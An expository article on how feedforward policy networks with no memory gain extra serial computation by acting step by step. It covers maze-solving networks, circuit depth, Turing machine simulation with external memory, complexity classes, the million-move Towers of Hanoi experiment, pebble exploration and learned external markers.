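# Acting Step by Step as Computation Outside a Feedforward Policy Network

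## What is a memoryless feedforward policy, and what limits a single decision?

A feedforward policy network picks an agent's next action by passing a signal once through a fixed number of layers. The agent may be a robot, a video game character or a program that operates a computer. At each step, the network receives a description of the current situation, computes an action and stores nothing for the next step. The number of layers therefore limits how many computations can be done in sequence to choose one action. But each action changes the situation the network receives next, so over many steps, part of the computation can happen outside the network.

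### States, observations and policies

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by rewarding it for the results of its actions. At each time step, the environment has a state, which is everything about it that affects what happens next. The agent receives an observation of all or part of the state and takes an action, and the environment moves to a new state. An episode runs from a starting state until the agent reaches a target or runs out of time. A policy is the rule that turns what the agent has observed into its next action. A deterministic policy always returns the same action for the same input. Other policies return probabilities, such as 70 percent for moving right and 10 percent for each of the other three directions, and the agent picks its action at random according to those probabilities.

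A memoryless policy uses only the current observation. Van Zuijlen and Antunes (2025), in *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs*, write it as π_t(a | o), the probability of taking action a at time t given observation o, and treat a deterministic policy as the special case in which one action has probability 1. In a POMDP, observations only partly reveal the state, so the best policy generally depends on the whole history of observations and actions, and a memoryless policy may perform worse. When the observation shows the full state, there is always an optimal policy that is both deterministic and memoryless, a textbook result that *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* (2023) restates.

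One example is an agent that moves through a maze on a grid. At each step it receives an image of the whole maze, including its own position and the target, and chooses one move. Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained such agents in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), with a mouse as the agent and a piece of cheese as the target. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues analysed one of the trained networks in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023). This network has 15 convolutional layers and 3.5 million parameters, the numbers set by training. At each step it receives a 64×64-pixel colour image and returns probabilities for five actions, the four directions and standing still.

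The mazes fill a grid of up to 25×25 squares, and the mouse starts in the bottom-left corner. Reaching the cheese earns a reward of 10 and ends the episode. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) used a variant of this environment and also ended an episode after 500 steps without success. The mazes contain no loops, so exactly one simple path joins any two squares. In such a maze, called a tree maze, exactly one neighbouring square lies on the route from the agent to its target. A memoryless policy could therefore choose the correct move at every square of every maze, provided that one pass through the network can compute that move.

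### Two limits on a forward pass

A forward pass is a single run of the network from input to output. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the products and applies a simple function to each sum, such as replacing negative values with zero. Schwarzschild, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *The Uncanny Similarity of Recurrence and Depth*, write a network of p layers as f(x) = ℓ_p ∘ … ∘ ℓ₂ ∘ ℓ₁(x), where the circles mean that each layer takes the previous layer's output as its input. A layer therefore cannot start until the previous one has finished, but all the units within a layer can compute at the same time.

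Serial depth is the length of the longest chain of operations in which each needs the result of the one before. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions but only three rounds, since four pairs can be added at once, then two, then one. In general, a sum of n numbers needs about log₂ n rounds. Counting layers measures serial depth only roughly, because it is unclear whether, for example, a normalisation step counts as a layer. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) avoids this problem by breaking the network into elementary operations on at most two numbers and measuring the longest path from input to output.

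Their worked example is a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each and one output. The first hidden layer multiplies and then applies its simple function, for a depth of two. The second multiplies, adds four numbers in two rounds and applies its function, for a depth of four. The output layer multiplies and adds, for a depth of three. A network that most people would describe as having two or three layers has a depth of at most nine. Nine is an upper bound because the formal definition uses the shallowest circuit that computes the same function, and nobody has a practical way to find that circuit.

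The definition also limits the circuit's size. Otherwise, a lookup table with the right answer for every possible input would count as a shallow way to compute anything. For mazes, such a table would need an entry for every position in every layout, so a network that handles unfamiliar mazes has to compute the route or a substitute for it.

The receptive field sets a different limit. A unit in a convolutional layer takes input from only a small patch of the layer below, typically 3×3 positions. A unit one layer higher takes input from a 3×3 patch of such units, and so depends indirectly on 5×5 positions of the input. After k such layers, this region, called the unit's receptive field, measures 2k + 1 positions on each side. If the target is outside the receptive field, the unit's output cannot depend on where the target is, whatever its weights.

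Extra convolutional layers add both depth and receptive field. Schwarzschild and colleagues separated the two effects with networks that received a picture of a maze and had to mark every pixel of the shortest path at once. The receptive field covered the whole picture after eight convolutions in their small mazes and after twelve in their large ones, but accuracy kept rising past a depth of 20 layers. They then spread the filters out so that each unit drew on a wider region without additional layers. On small mazes, the feedforward networks with these wider filters solved 75.6 percent at a depth of 8 and 95.0 percent at a depth of 20. Networks that reused the same layer several times scored almost the same as networks with an equal number of distinct layers, so the gain did not come from extra parameters. Marking a complete path is harder than naming one move, so these results don't directly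 measure how many layers a single move needs, but they do show that a network can have the entire maze in its receptive field and still lack the depth to solve it.

Many networks place a fully connected layer after the convolutions. Each unit in it takes a weighted sum over all positions in the layer below, so its receptive field is the whole image. This adds little depth, since a thousand inputs can be summed in about ten rounds of pairwise addition. But the layer only applies fixed weights to what the convolutions have already worked out. It can combine the facts that one corridor is open at the far left and another is blocked at the top, but it cannot follow a corridor from square to square, because each step depends on where the previous one led.

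### Counting rounds of breadth-first search

Breadth-first search is the standard way to find a shortest path in a maze, and it suits a layered network well. The search starts by marking the target, and in each round it marks every open square next to one already marked. After k rounds, the marked squares are exactly those within k moves of the target. If the agent stands 40 moves away, the search marks the next square on the route in round 39 and the agent's own square in round 40. The correct move is toward the neighbour that the search marked first.

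Ringel and de Bem (2018), in *Critical Percolation as a Framework to Analyze the Training of Deep Networks*, showed that a convolutional network can carry out this procedure exactly, with one round per layer. Each layer receives the maze and the current marks, and with suitable weights a unit switches on if its square is open and either that square or one of its four neighbours is already marked. Their network had to decide whether a path existed between two places. At depth d, it recognised a maze as solvable only if the shortest path had length d or less. In the worst case, the path winds through much of the grid, so the depth has to grow with the number of squares. *Generation of Paths in a Maze using a Deep Network without Learning* (2020) puts the longest possible path in an n×n grid at about n²/2, although n to 2n layers were enough for most of the layouts it covers.

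In a full-size maze, the start is at least 20 columns and 20 rows from the top-right 5×5 region, where the cheese lay during training. The route therefore takes at least 40 moves, and usually more because corridors wind. If each layer performs one round of breadth-first search, the search needs about 40 layers, but the maze network has only 15 convolutional layers.

This count is an estimate and could be too high or too low. A 64×64 image of a 25×25 grid gives each square about two and a half pixels, so an early 3×3 filter carries information across less than half a square. Halfway through the network, the image has shrunk to 16×16 positions, and one layer reaches across more than a square and a half. Searching from both ends halves the count but still leaves it above 15. One set of marks can spread from the target and another from the agent, with each of the agent's marks labeled with the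 first move that led to it. The two sets meet after about 20 rounds, and a fully connected layer can read off the label wherever they meet.

A network could search faster by storing, for every pair of squares, whether a path of at most k moves joins them. One more round of computation would extend this to 2k moves, by checking whether some middle square lies within k moves of both ends. Six such rounds would extend the reach from 1 move to 64. But the network would have to be wide, because a grid of 625 squares has 390,625 ordered pairs, whereas the layer that Mini and colleagues examined halfway through the maze network holds 32,768 numbers. So depth alone does not rule out solving a maze in one pass, and the claim that 15 layers are too few depends on what a network of this width can do. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite a theoretical result that planning probably has no shallow solution,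 but it concerns decision problems in general, where actions may have random outcomes, and does not cover a maze in which every move succeeds.

Training may not find an algorithm even if the network can represent it. Ringel and de Bem trained their network on 16×16 mazes, and it learned a version of breadth-first search from 3 of 7 random initializations, with an error of about 9 percent against a baseline of 50 percent. On 32×32 mazes, it never learned the search and relied on crude cues instead, such as the number of blocked squares near the centre.

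Planning networks give similar evidence. A value iteration network repeatedly updates its estimate of how good each square is from the estimates of the neighbouring squares. It makes one update per layer, so information about the target spreads outward as in breadth-first search. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Value Iteration Networks to 5000 Layers for Extreme Long-Term Planning*, found that the original design's success rate fell to zero in 35×35 mazes once the route exceeded 60 steps. Their version, with 5,000 layers, handled routes of up to 1,800 steps in 100×100 mazes, but they had also improved how the network represents walls, so the gain was not due to depth alone.

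The maze network has 15 convolutional layers, probably too few to trace a 40-move route in one pass, yet Mini and colleagues recorded it travelling from the bottom-left corner to the top-right one. Recomputing after each step means it never has to trace the whole route in one pass, but this cannot fully explain its success, since the agents that Wang and colleagues tested also moved one square at a time and the shallower ones still failed on long routes. Part of the explanation may be that the required lookahead, which is how much of the layout a correct next move depends on, can be much shorter than the distance to the target.

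If no single pass contains the route and it emerges only over the episode, it is unclear whether the agent's trajectory, its sequence of states and actions, counts as search toward a goal. It is also unclear what a limit on the depth of each decision shows about an agent that can keep acting.

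## How does acting add serial steps to a network of fixed depth?

One equation describes how each action feeds into the network's next input. Write s(t) for the state of the environment at step t, π for the policy, and F for the rule by which the environment turns a state and an action into a new state. If the agent observes the whole state, then

s(t+1) = F(s(t), π(s(t))).

The first two steps are s(1) = F(s(0), π(s(0))) and s(2) = F(s(1), π(s(1))). The second action depends on s(1), which depends on the first action, the output of the last layer in the first pass. If the network has D layers, the second action therefore follows a chain of 2D layers, and the action at step T follows a chain of T × D layers. The maze network has 15 convolutional layers, so a route of 40 moves gives a chain of 600.

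That figure is a maximum, because the passes form a chain only if an action changes the state in a way that affects a later action. An agent that moves right whatever it observes also runs its network 40 times, but its later passes use nothing from the earlier ones. In the maze, little information carries over between passes. The network does not keep the 32,768 numbers it holds halfway through a pass, and if the walls are fixed, only the mouse's position changes. That position is one of at most 625 squares, which is less than ten bits of information, although other environments can hold far more. The network receives the whole layout again at every step, so the layout doesn't need to be carried over.

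The environment also computes. In a maze, F only checks for a wall and moves the mouse by one square, but when a program operates a computer, a single click can sort a table with a million rows. T × D counts only the network's layers, so the full chain also includes whatever F does between passes.

### A fixed plan and a closed loop

An agent could instead choose all its actions at the start and carry them out without observing the results. Suppose a route needs 60 moves and each succeeds with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The fixed plan works only if all 60 moves succeed, which has probability 0.9⁶⁰, or about 0.002.

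In a closed loop, the agent chooses each action after observing the effect of the previous one. Suppose a walker starts 60 squares from the end of a straight corridor. Before each step it checks its position and aims for the end, but one time in ten it slips back a square instead of moving forward one. It gains 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 squares per step on average, so it needs about 60 / 0.8 = 75 steps to reach the end, with a standard deviation of about 6.5. Without slips it would need 60.

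In a straight corridor, the right move is always forward, so even a blind walker that took 100 steps would nearly always reach the end. Looking matters once the route has turns. After one slip, an agent following a fixed plan carries out every remaining instruction from the wrong square. A closed-loop agent, which looks before each move, only has to find the right move for its current square, and that move doesn't depend on how it got there. It can still fail if a slip is irreversible or if its policy has no good move for squares off the route.

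Language models show a similar decline when they write out a long plan in one go. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a stack of disks has to be moved from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a disk on a smaller one. The models had to list the first c moves for ten disks in a single answer. The prompt gave an explicit algorithm for finding each move from its number, so the models did not have to work out a strategy. The results fitted a model in which small random errors accumulate, which the paper takes as evidence against a failure of reasoning.

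### Computing parity by walking

In the straight corridor, the agent's position records only its progress, but it can also record the result of a calculation. Take a corridor with two lanes, numbered 0 and 1, and n columns, each with a switch that is either on or off. The agent starts in lane 0 and moves one column to the right at every step. If the switch in its current column is on, it changes lanes as it moves. Let x(t) be 1 if the switch in column t is on and 0 if it is off, and let ℓ(t) be the agent's lane. Then

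ℓ(t+1) = ℓ(t) + x(t) (mod 2).

With four switches set to on, off, on, on, the agent goes from lane 0 to lane 1, stays in lane 1, returns to lane 0 and ends in lane 1. In general, it ends in lane 1 if an odd number of switches are on and in lane 0 otherwise, so its final lane is the parity of the n bits. At each step the agent reads only one bit and picks one of two actions, "right" or "right and across", yet its final lane depends on every switch.

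In this version the environment does the adding, since "across" turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. If the two actions instead meant "go to lane 0" and "go to lane 1", the policy would have to read its own lane as well as the switch and choose lane 1 exactly when the two bits differ. A single layer of weighted sums and thresholds cannot compute this function, called exclusive or, but two layers can. Over the episode, the network would then compute n exclusive-ors in sequence, with the lane storing the intermediate result between them.

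Unlike the walker, the agent in this corridor cannot recover from a slip. If it takes the wrong lane once, nothing it observes later reveals the mistake, because both lanes look normal. With an error probability of e per step, the final lane after n switches is correct with probability (1 + (1 − 2e)ⁿ)/2. For 60 switches, that is about 65 percent at an error rate of 1 percent, and about 50 percent at the walker's error rate of 10 percent. A closed loop corrects errors when the current observation is enough to determine the right move, but it can't repair a stored result that the agent has no way to check.

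A shallow network that receives all the switches at once can also compute parity if it is wide enough, so parity doesn't require a long chain of steps. Suppose the network has n hidden units for n switches, and unit k is active when at least k switches are on. The output unit adds the hidden units with weights that alternate between +1 and −1, starting with +1. If three switches are on, the first three hidden units are active and the sum is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. If four are on, the sum is 0. This takes two layers for any n, although the width grows with n and the final sum needs about log₂ n rounds of pairwise addition. For 64 switches, that is about six rounds, compared with 64 steps of walking. The loop's advantage here is that it needs only a tiny policy that reads one bit at a time.

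### Simulating a Turing machine

An agent that can write on its environment can compute much more than parity. A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer. It has a tape divided into cells that each hold one symbol, a head that reads one cell at a time, and a control state, which is one of a fixed number of internal settings. In each cycle, the machine looks up its control state and the symbol under the head in a finite table. The table gives the symbol to write, the direction to move the head by one cell, and the next control state. Every algorithm can be run by some Turing machine.

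A memoryless policy can replace a Turing machine's transition table. The table has a fixed number of entries, so a feedforward network of constant size can reproduce it for inputs of any length. The agent's actions are writing a symbol and moving the head, and the tape is part of the environment. An ordinary Turing machine stores its control state internally between cycles. A memoryless policy can't do this, so the control state must be stored in the environment, where the policy can read it at the next step.

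A feedforward policy needs memory it can rewrite to simulate U₁₅,₂, a universal Turing machine with 15 control states and two symbols. A universal machine can run any other Turing machine by reading its description from the tape. If U₁₅,₂ reads a 0 in control state A, it writes a 0, moves right and switches to state B. If it reads a 0 in state B, it writes a 1, moves right and switches to state C. A policy that received only the 0 would have to treat the two cases alike. Four extra bits, which the policy can read and rewrite at every step, are enough to tell the 15 states apart.

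Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, built this machine around an existing language model, Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B, without changing its weights. A dictionary outside the model holds the tape, one entry per cell. Two more entries, "op" and "i", hold the prompt for the current control state and the position of the head. In each cycle, a simple program fetches the prompt from "op", inserts the symbol at position "i" and passes the text to the model. The model's answer specifies what to write, how to change "i" and which prompt to put in "op" next. Only a finite set of prompts can occur, so checking the model's answer to each one is enough to prove that the simulation is exact.

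If the program around the model did all the difficult computation, the result would show little about the model. Schuurmans therefore restricted that program to text matching and simple counting that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can do. The ability to run any algorithm then comes from combining the model with the dictionary, since neither has it alone.

The dictionary also has to be writable and able to grow. *Transcript-Managed Transformers* (2026) points out that a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can be in only finitely many situations if it reads only a bounded window of text, however much old text the system keeps elsewhere. A read-only archive doesn't help either. The system can become universal if it has a store that it can update and later consult, with a suitable way of addressing the entries. By the same reasoning, a mouse in a fixed maze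 of 625 squares can be in at most 625 situations, so no policy makes it a general-purpose computer.

Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* that one fixed transformer with limited numerical precision cannot evaluate arithmetic expressions of unlimited length, even if it writes out intermediate steps. In very long texts, its encoding of positions starts to repeat, and some of the weights it gives to earlier words become too small to represent. But an agent made of such transformers, with a memory module and simple tools, can simulate any Turing machine. The proofs show that suitable weights or prompts exist, but not that training would find them.

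### Polynomial time, polynomial space and shallow circuits

The Turing machine simulation lets us compare loops with shallow networks by the problems each can solve as the input grows. Suppose the number of steps is at most polynomial in the input length n, meaning that it grows no faster than some fixed power of n. A constant-size policy with a writable tape can then solve every problem in P, the class of problems that a Turing machine can solve in polynomial time. It can't solve any others if an ordinary computer can work out each action and each change of the environment in polynomial time, because that computer could then simulate the whole episode in polynomial time.

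If the length of the tape is polynomial in n but the number of steps has no limit, the loop can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory. Such an episode can be very long. A tape of 20 cells with two symbols, read by a machine with 15 control states, can be in 15 × 20 × 2²⁰ configurations, or about 315 million. A deterministic loop that returns to an earlier configuration repeats forever, so any run that ends must end within that many steps. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025) proves a matching result for a transformer that uses its context window as the tape, where the window's length corresponds to the Turing machine's memory up to a constant factor. In that construction, each token, the unit of text that the model reads and writes, holds a tape symbol and the control state.

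Complexity theorists model a single pass through a network of fixed depth as a circuit of constant depth whose size is polynomial in n. The circuit's power depends on the kinds of gates it uses. The class AC⁰ allows NOT gates, as well as AND and OR gates with any number of inputs. AC⁰ circuits cannot compute parity, and Johan Håstad's switching lemma strengthened this result in the 1980s by showing that constant-depth circuits need exponentially many such gates to do so. ACC⁰ adds to AC⁰ gates that count modulo a fixed number, while TC⁰ instead adds majority gates, which switch on if more than half of their inputs are on.

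| Gates in the constant-depth circuit | Parity | Is some problem in P out of reach? | Is some problem in PSPACE out of reach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND, OR, NOT (AC⁰) | impossible | proved | proved |
| the same plus modular counting (ACC⁰) | possible | conjectured | proved for uniform circuits |
| AND, OR, NOT and majority (TC⁰) | possible | conjectured | proved for uniform circuits |

Circuits are uniform if one simple program can generate the circuit for every input length. A computer can evaluate uniform TC⁰ circuits with memory that grows only like log n. Strictly more problems can be solved with polynomial memory than with logarithmic memory, so uniform TC⁰ circuits cannot solve every problem in PSPACE. It is not known whether nonuniform TC⁰ circuits can. It is also not known whether PSPACE is larger than P, though most researchers expect that it is.

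Neural network units compute weighted sums, so TC⁰ matches them best, which is why the two-layer network above could compute parity. The proved gap between AC⁰ and P therefore doesn't carry over to neural networks. Most researchers believe that a loop with polynomially many steps can solve problems that no constant-depth network of polynomial width can, but nobody has proved it. These results describe how resources grow with n. They don't determine what 15 layers can do in a 25×25 maze, since a wide enough shallow circuit exists for any single size.

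### A million moves in the Towers of Hanoi

Solving the Towers of Hanoi takes little memory but many steps. With 20 disks, each on one of three pegs, the state fits in 32 bits, but the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) completed this task by calling a language model afresh for every move. In earlier tests that they cite, the best models of the time had to produce the whole solution themselves, and they did so reliably only up to five or six disks, which takes at most 63 moves.

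Each call went to gpt-4.1-mini, a relatively small OpenAI model. The prompt contained the rules of the puzzle, the current position of the disks, the previous move and a procedure for choosing the next one. The procedure was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move had not involved it, and otherwise to make the only legal move with another disk. The call returned the next move and the resulting position, and both went into the next prompt.

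The procedure fixes every move, so the model didn't have to discover how to solve the puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues chose this design to test whether a model can follow clear instructions over a long task, and they treat finding a strategy as a separate ability. Each call uses the previous move as its control state. In principle, the position of the disks determines the next move, because the shortest solution never visits the same position twice, but working out the move from the position alone means taking all 20 disks into account. Given the previous move, a call only has to check whether the smallest disk moved last and then compare the top disks on the pegs.

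The model computed the new position of the disks itself, without a separate simulator, so its calls had to compute F as well as π. As in the parity corridor, a wrong position in the next prompt would have become the starting point for all later moves, and nothing would have revealed the mistake. The system therefore had to catch errors before they entered the state.

It did this by voting. For each move, it sampled several answers and accepted one only when it was three votes ahead of every alternative. It also threw out answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, since these contained more errors. If a single answer is correct with probability p and all wrong answers agree with one another, which is the worst case, an answer that wins by k votes is correct with probability

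1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

Short answers had an error rate of roughly one in a thousand. At that rate, the chance of getting 1,048,575 single answers in a row without an error would be about 10⁻⁴⁵⁶. Requiring a lead of three votes lowers the error rate per move to about one in a billion and raises the chance of a flawless run to about 99.9 percent. This calculation assumes that errors are independent, which was not always true. Move 10,241 took 18 rounds of voting because several answers made the same mistake of reading one peg's list of disks from the wrong end and treating the bottom disk as the top one. The correct answer still won, and the full run contained no errors.

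The calls shared only the position and the last move, but each one took many forward passes. A language model runs its network once for every token it writes, and the shortest answer the paper prints has 256 tokens. The experiment therefore shows that a chain of more than a million memoryless decisions can succeed, but each decision took hundreds of passes and several votes.

Feedback from an actual environment after each move doesn't guarantee success either. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) let Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 play the puzzle move by move with up to eight disks. The environment blocked illegal moves and reported each new position, and the models also received their full move history. They failed with fewer disks than when they wrote the whole solution at once, often because they kept returning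 to earlier positions. The models had to search for the solution themselves, and Su and colleagues ran each setting only once and used no voting, so it is hard to tell which difference from the million-move run mattered most.

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, kept the conditions closer to those of the million-move run by supplying the solution strategy and using a separate call for every move, with only the current state as context. They tested OpenAI's o4-mini on the Towers of Hanoi and on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of pieces swap places by sliding and jumping. In the Towers of Hanoi, the model had a low error rate on every move. In Checkers Jumping, most moves were just as easy, but it got a few wrong more than half the time. Voting makes errors on those moves more likely. If an answer is correct with probability 0.4, the formula above gives the correct answer a 23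 percent chance of winning by three votes, and a larger margin lowers the chance further.

The largest puzzle o4-mini could solve grew from 11 pieces of each colour to 13 when the model predicted eight moves ahead at the difficult points and its predictions from neighbouring positions were compared. The larger puzzle takes 195 moves, and the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks takes more than 5,000 times as many, so a few hard moves limited the method far more than the total number of moves did.

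## What can the environment remember for the agent?

In the parity corridor, the simulated Turing machine and the million-move run, something outside the network carried an intermediate result from one step to the next. Working memory is information a system produces at one step and reads at a later one, wherever the system keeps it. A feedforward policy stores nothing internally between steps, so its working memory is limited to what the environment holds, and it can use only the part it observes.

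### Positions and marks

An object with S possible states can store at most log₂ S bits. In a 25×25 tree maze, every second square in every second row is open, which gives 13 × 13 = 169 squares, and joining them into a tree takes another 168. The mouse can stand on any of these 337 squares, so its position can store at most log₂ 337 bits, or about 8.4. The mouse can't use these bits freely, because it also has to follow its route, and the square that would record an intermediate result may lie in the wrong direction. The parity corridor avoided this conflict by having two lanes that both led to the end.

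Now suppose the mouse can mark the square it is standing on and erase the mark later. Marks on the 337 squares can form 2³³⁷ patterns, so they add 337 bits. In general, with N squares, one erasable mark per square adds N bits to the log₂ N bits of the position.

Permanent marks hold as many bits at any one moment as erasable marks but support far less computation. While the marks stay the same, a deterministic memoryless policy chooses its action from the position alone, so within 337 steps the mouse either adds a mark or returns to an earlier position and repeats itself forever. It can add at most 337 marks, so any run that ends must end within 338 × 337 = 113,906 steps. Erasable marks raise this limit to 337 × 2³³⁷ steps, a number with 104 digits.

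Breadth-first search, for example, needs the extra bits because it has to remember its frontier between rounds. The frontier is the set of squares it marked in the latest round. A frontier of two squares could be any of 337 × 336 / 2 = 56,616 pairs, but the agent's position has only 337 possible values. Specifying ten squares takes about 62 bits. Marks can represent any set of squares, so they can hold a frontier of any size.

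An agent that sees the whole layout could use less storage. The layout, the target and the number of completed rounds determine the frontier, and the position could encode the number of rounds. But the network would have to recompute every earlier round in a single pass, whereas with the marks in view it only has to compute the next one.

The mouse marks squares one at a time, so partway through a round it has to tell new marks from old ones. It can do this by labelling each square with the remainder when its distance from the start of the search is divided by 3. Neighbouring open squares differ in distance by at most one, so the labels show which neighbour is closer to the start. The closer neighbour of a square labelled 1 is labelled 0, and the closer neighbour of a square labelled 0 is labelled 2. Three labels and a blank take two bits per square, or 674 bits for the whole maze. Once the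 labels are in place, a memoryless policy that sees only its own square and the four around it can follow a shortest path back to the start.

The mouse has to walk to each square it marks, though, which takes time. Going down every branch of the 337-square tree and back takes at most 2 × 336 = 672 moves, and breadth-first search usually takes more because the mouse has to cross between branches in every round. A program that stores its marks in a file can usually jump straight to the entry it needs.

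### Exploring mazes with pebbles

In the 1970s, computer scientists asked how much memory an explorer needs if it can't see the whole maze. Their explorer was a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. *On Reduction of Automata in Labyrinths* (Kilibarda, 2017) formalizes this setup. At each square, the automaton receives the set of open directions (north, east, south and west). Those directions and its current state determine which way it goes and which state it enters next. A maze is a trap for an automaton if the automaton starts at the entrance and never reaches the exit.

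Budach proved in 1975 that every finite automaton has a trap, and published the full proof in 1978. Hoffmann (1981), in *One pebble does not suffice to search plane labyrinths*, states the result as the claim that no finite automaton can search all finite plane labyrinths. This rules out a single automaton that explores every maze, but for each maze there is an automaton that can explore it, because with enough states it can store a complete route. Disser, Hackfeld and Klimm (2018), in *Tight bounds for undirected graph exploration with pebbles and multiple agents*, write that no agent with finite memory can explore "any finite maze", which is true only if "any" means "every".

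A deterministic memoryless policy that sees only which neighbouring squares are open is a finite automaton with one state, so Budach's theorem applies to it. The theorem doesn't apply to the maze network, which sees the whole layout, or to a policy that picks moves at random. A random walk needs no memory and will almost certainly visit every square of a finite maze eventually. In a tree of 337 squares, it takes at most 2 × 336² = 225,792 steps on average, compared with 672 for a systematic tour.

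Pebbles also get around the theorem. A pebble is a marker that the automaton can carry, put down, recognise when it comes back, and pick up. As Disser and colleagues recount, Shah showed that five pebbles are enough to explore every maze, Blum and Sakoda reduced the number to four, and Blum and Kozen to two in 1978. Hoffmann then proved that one is not enough.

The automaton needs its compass as well as its pebbles. Budach's automata had a compass but no pebbles, and they failed. Without a compass, no fixed number of pebbles is enough to explore every planar graph, which is a network that can be drawn on paper without crossing lines. Rollik proved that for any fixed team of finite automata there is a planar graph the team can't explore, and an automaton with p pebbles can do no more than a team of p + 1 automata.

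Two pebbles in a maze of 337 squares hold only about 17 bits. *Planning*-style maze algorithms that use a counter in place of pebbles help show why so few bits are enough.

*Algorithms for maze searching* describes an explorer made of a finite automaton and a binary counter. After walking around a closed loop, the explorer has to know whether it went clockwise. If the loop doesn't cross itself, right turns minus left turns equals 4 for a clockwise loop and −4 for a counterclockwise one. The explorer only needs to store the remainder of this count when divided by 3, which has three possible values, because 4 and −4 leave different remainders, 1 and 2. The counter tracks how many rows north or south the explorer has moved, which can't be shortened in this way. For 25 rows that takes five bits, and the distance between two pebbles can represent the same number.

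The explorer's position also holds 8.4 bits, but the explorer can't tell where it is because squares with the same openings look alike. A pebble left on one square makes that square recognisable.

Disser and colleagues worked out the exact trade-off between memory and pebbles for exploring general networks of n unlabelled places. Without pebbles, the memory an agent needs grows like log n. With a constant amount of memory, the number of pebbles it needs grows like log log n. In their algorithm, the agent starts with a few bits of memory, which are enough to walk a fixed route through a limited number of places. It then stores information by placing a few pebbles along the route. A few pebbles on L places hold a few times log₂ L bits, which is enough to walk a longer route through more places, and the agent repeats the procedure. About log log n repetitions are enough to cover the network.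 Reading this memory is slow because the agent has to walk to each pebble.

Trees are easier to explore. An agent that remembers only which exit it arrived by, and always leaves by the next one around, eventually visits every node, but it doesn't know when it has finished. To stop after visiting all n nodes, it needs memory that grows at least as fast as log log log n. To visit them all and then stop at its starting point, it needs memory that grows like log n.

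### Learning what to write

A trained policy has to learn what to write and how to use it later. Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling, in *Learning Policies with External Memory* (1999), gave a memoryless policy a few bits of storage that it could read as part of its observation and change through its actions. In one of their tasks, a cart has to drive along a track to a loading point and back to an unloading point, but it can't see whether it is loaded. The right direction in the middle of the track depends on the load, so a deterministic memoryless policy must fail because it always does the same thing there. With one bit of storage, the cart can set the bit at the unloading point, drive right while it is set, clear it at the loading point and then drive left.

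A policy could change the memory and move in the same step, but this multiplies the number of actions by 2ᴸ for L bits. With four moves and five bits, it would have 128 actions. Peshkin and colleagues instead added separate actions for setting and clearing a bit, which keeps the number of actions small but uses a step for every change to the memory.

Learning is harder because the bit means nothing until the policy uses it consistently. Early in training, when the cart sees the middle of the track with the bit set, it may be loaded in one trial and empty in the next. Peshkin and colleagues compared two learning algorithms, SARSA and a modified version of VAPS, over 50 runs of 1,000 trials each. On a track with five locations, most runs of both algorithms reached the shortest possible trial of nine steps, although some later got worse.

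They then added a second loading point where loading earned a punishment. VAPS consistently came close to the best policy, but SARSA did not. After a bad trial, SARSA lowers the value of every choice made, whereas VAPS changes unlikely choices more than likely ones, so it mostly penalises the rare wrong choice. So even with a single bit of memory, success depended on how the algorithm spread the penalty across choices.

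*Use of External Markers by Reactive Agents as an Easier Evolutionary Route* (Mahato, Kaliyur and colleagues, 2024) later compared markers in the world with memory inside the network. The agent had to catch two balls that fell at different speeds.

In one experiment, an agent had to catch a fast ball and then a slow one. After it caught the fast ball, the slow one was out of sensor range, so the agent had to remember which way to go. An evolutionary algorithm changed the networks' weights and connections over up to 100 generations, in 150 runs for each type of network. Feedforward networks that could drop markers and sense them solved the task in every run. Recurrent networks, which feed their own activity back into the next step, solved it in 36 percent of runs, and feedforward networks that also received delayed copies of earlier inputs solved it in 61 to 77 percent.

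The marker networks had two extra sensors and an extra output, so the networks differed in more than where they stored memory. Recurrent networks can represent a solution, so the 36 percent also reflects what this algorithm found in 100 generations. But the experiment does show a feedforward network writing and using its own working memory. *Reactive Agents Learn to Add Epistemic Structures to the World* (Chandrasekharan and Stewart, 2004) had already reported that agents with only reactive behaviour can learn to add helpful structures to their surroundings. The study used both a genetic algorithm and Q-learning, which estimates how much future reward each action will bring.

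### Paths and trails as memory

An environment can also keep a record that the agent never chose to write. *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (Martin, Mince and colleagues, 2026) defines an observation o as an artifact if any agent that observes o must have made a particular different observation, o′, earlier. The paper's example is a reader who folds the corner of a page. When she later sees the folded page, she can be certain she saw it unfolded before.

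Their Artifact Reduction Theorem concerns how well the agent's history predicts its next observation, O. The mutual information I(O; H) is the average number of bits that the history H provides about O. If H contains m observations, including an artifact and the earlier observation it points to, there is a shorter history H′ with m − 1 observations such that

I(O; H) = I(O; H′).

Removing o′ from the history H gives H′. By the chain rule for mutual information, I(O; H) equals I(O; H′) plus the information o′ adds about O once H′ is known. The artifact is still in H′ and determines o′, so o′ adds nothing. If several artifacts determine different observations, the same step removes one observation for each.

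The proof requires an artifact to show when the earlier observation happened, but the definition only requires it to show that the observation happened at some point. A footprint, for example, shows that someone passed but not at which step. The theorem also does not quantify how much memory a learner saves.

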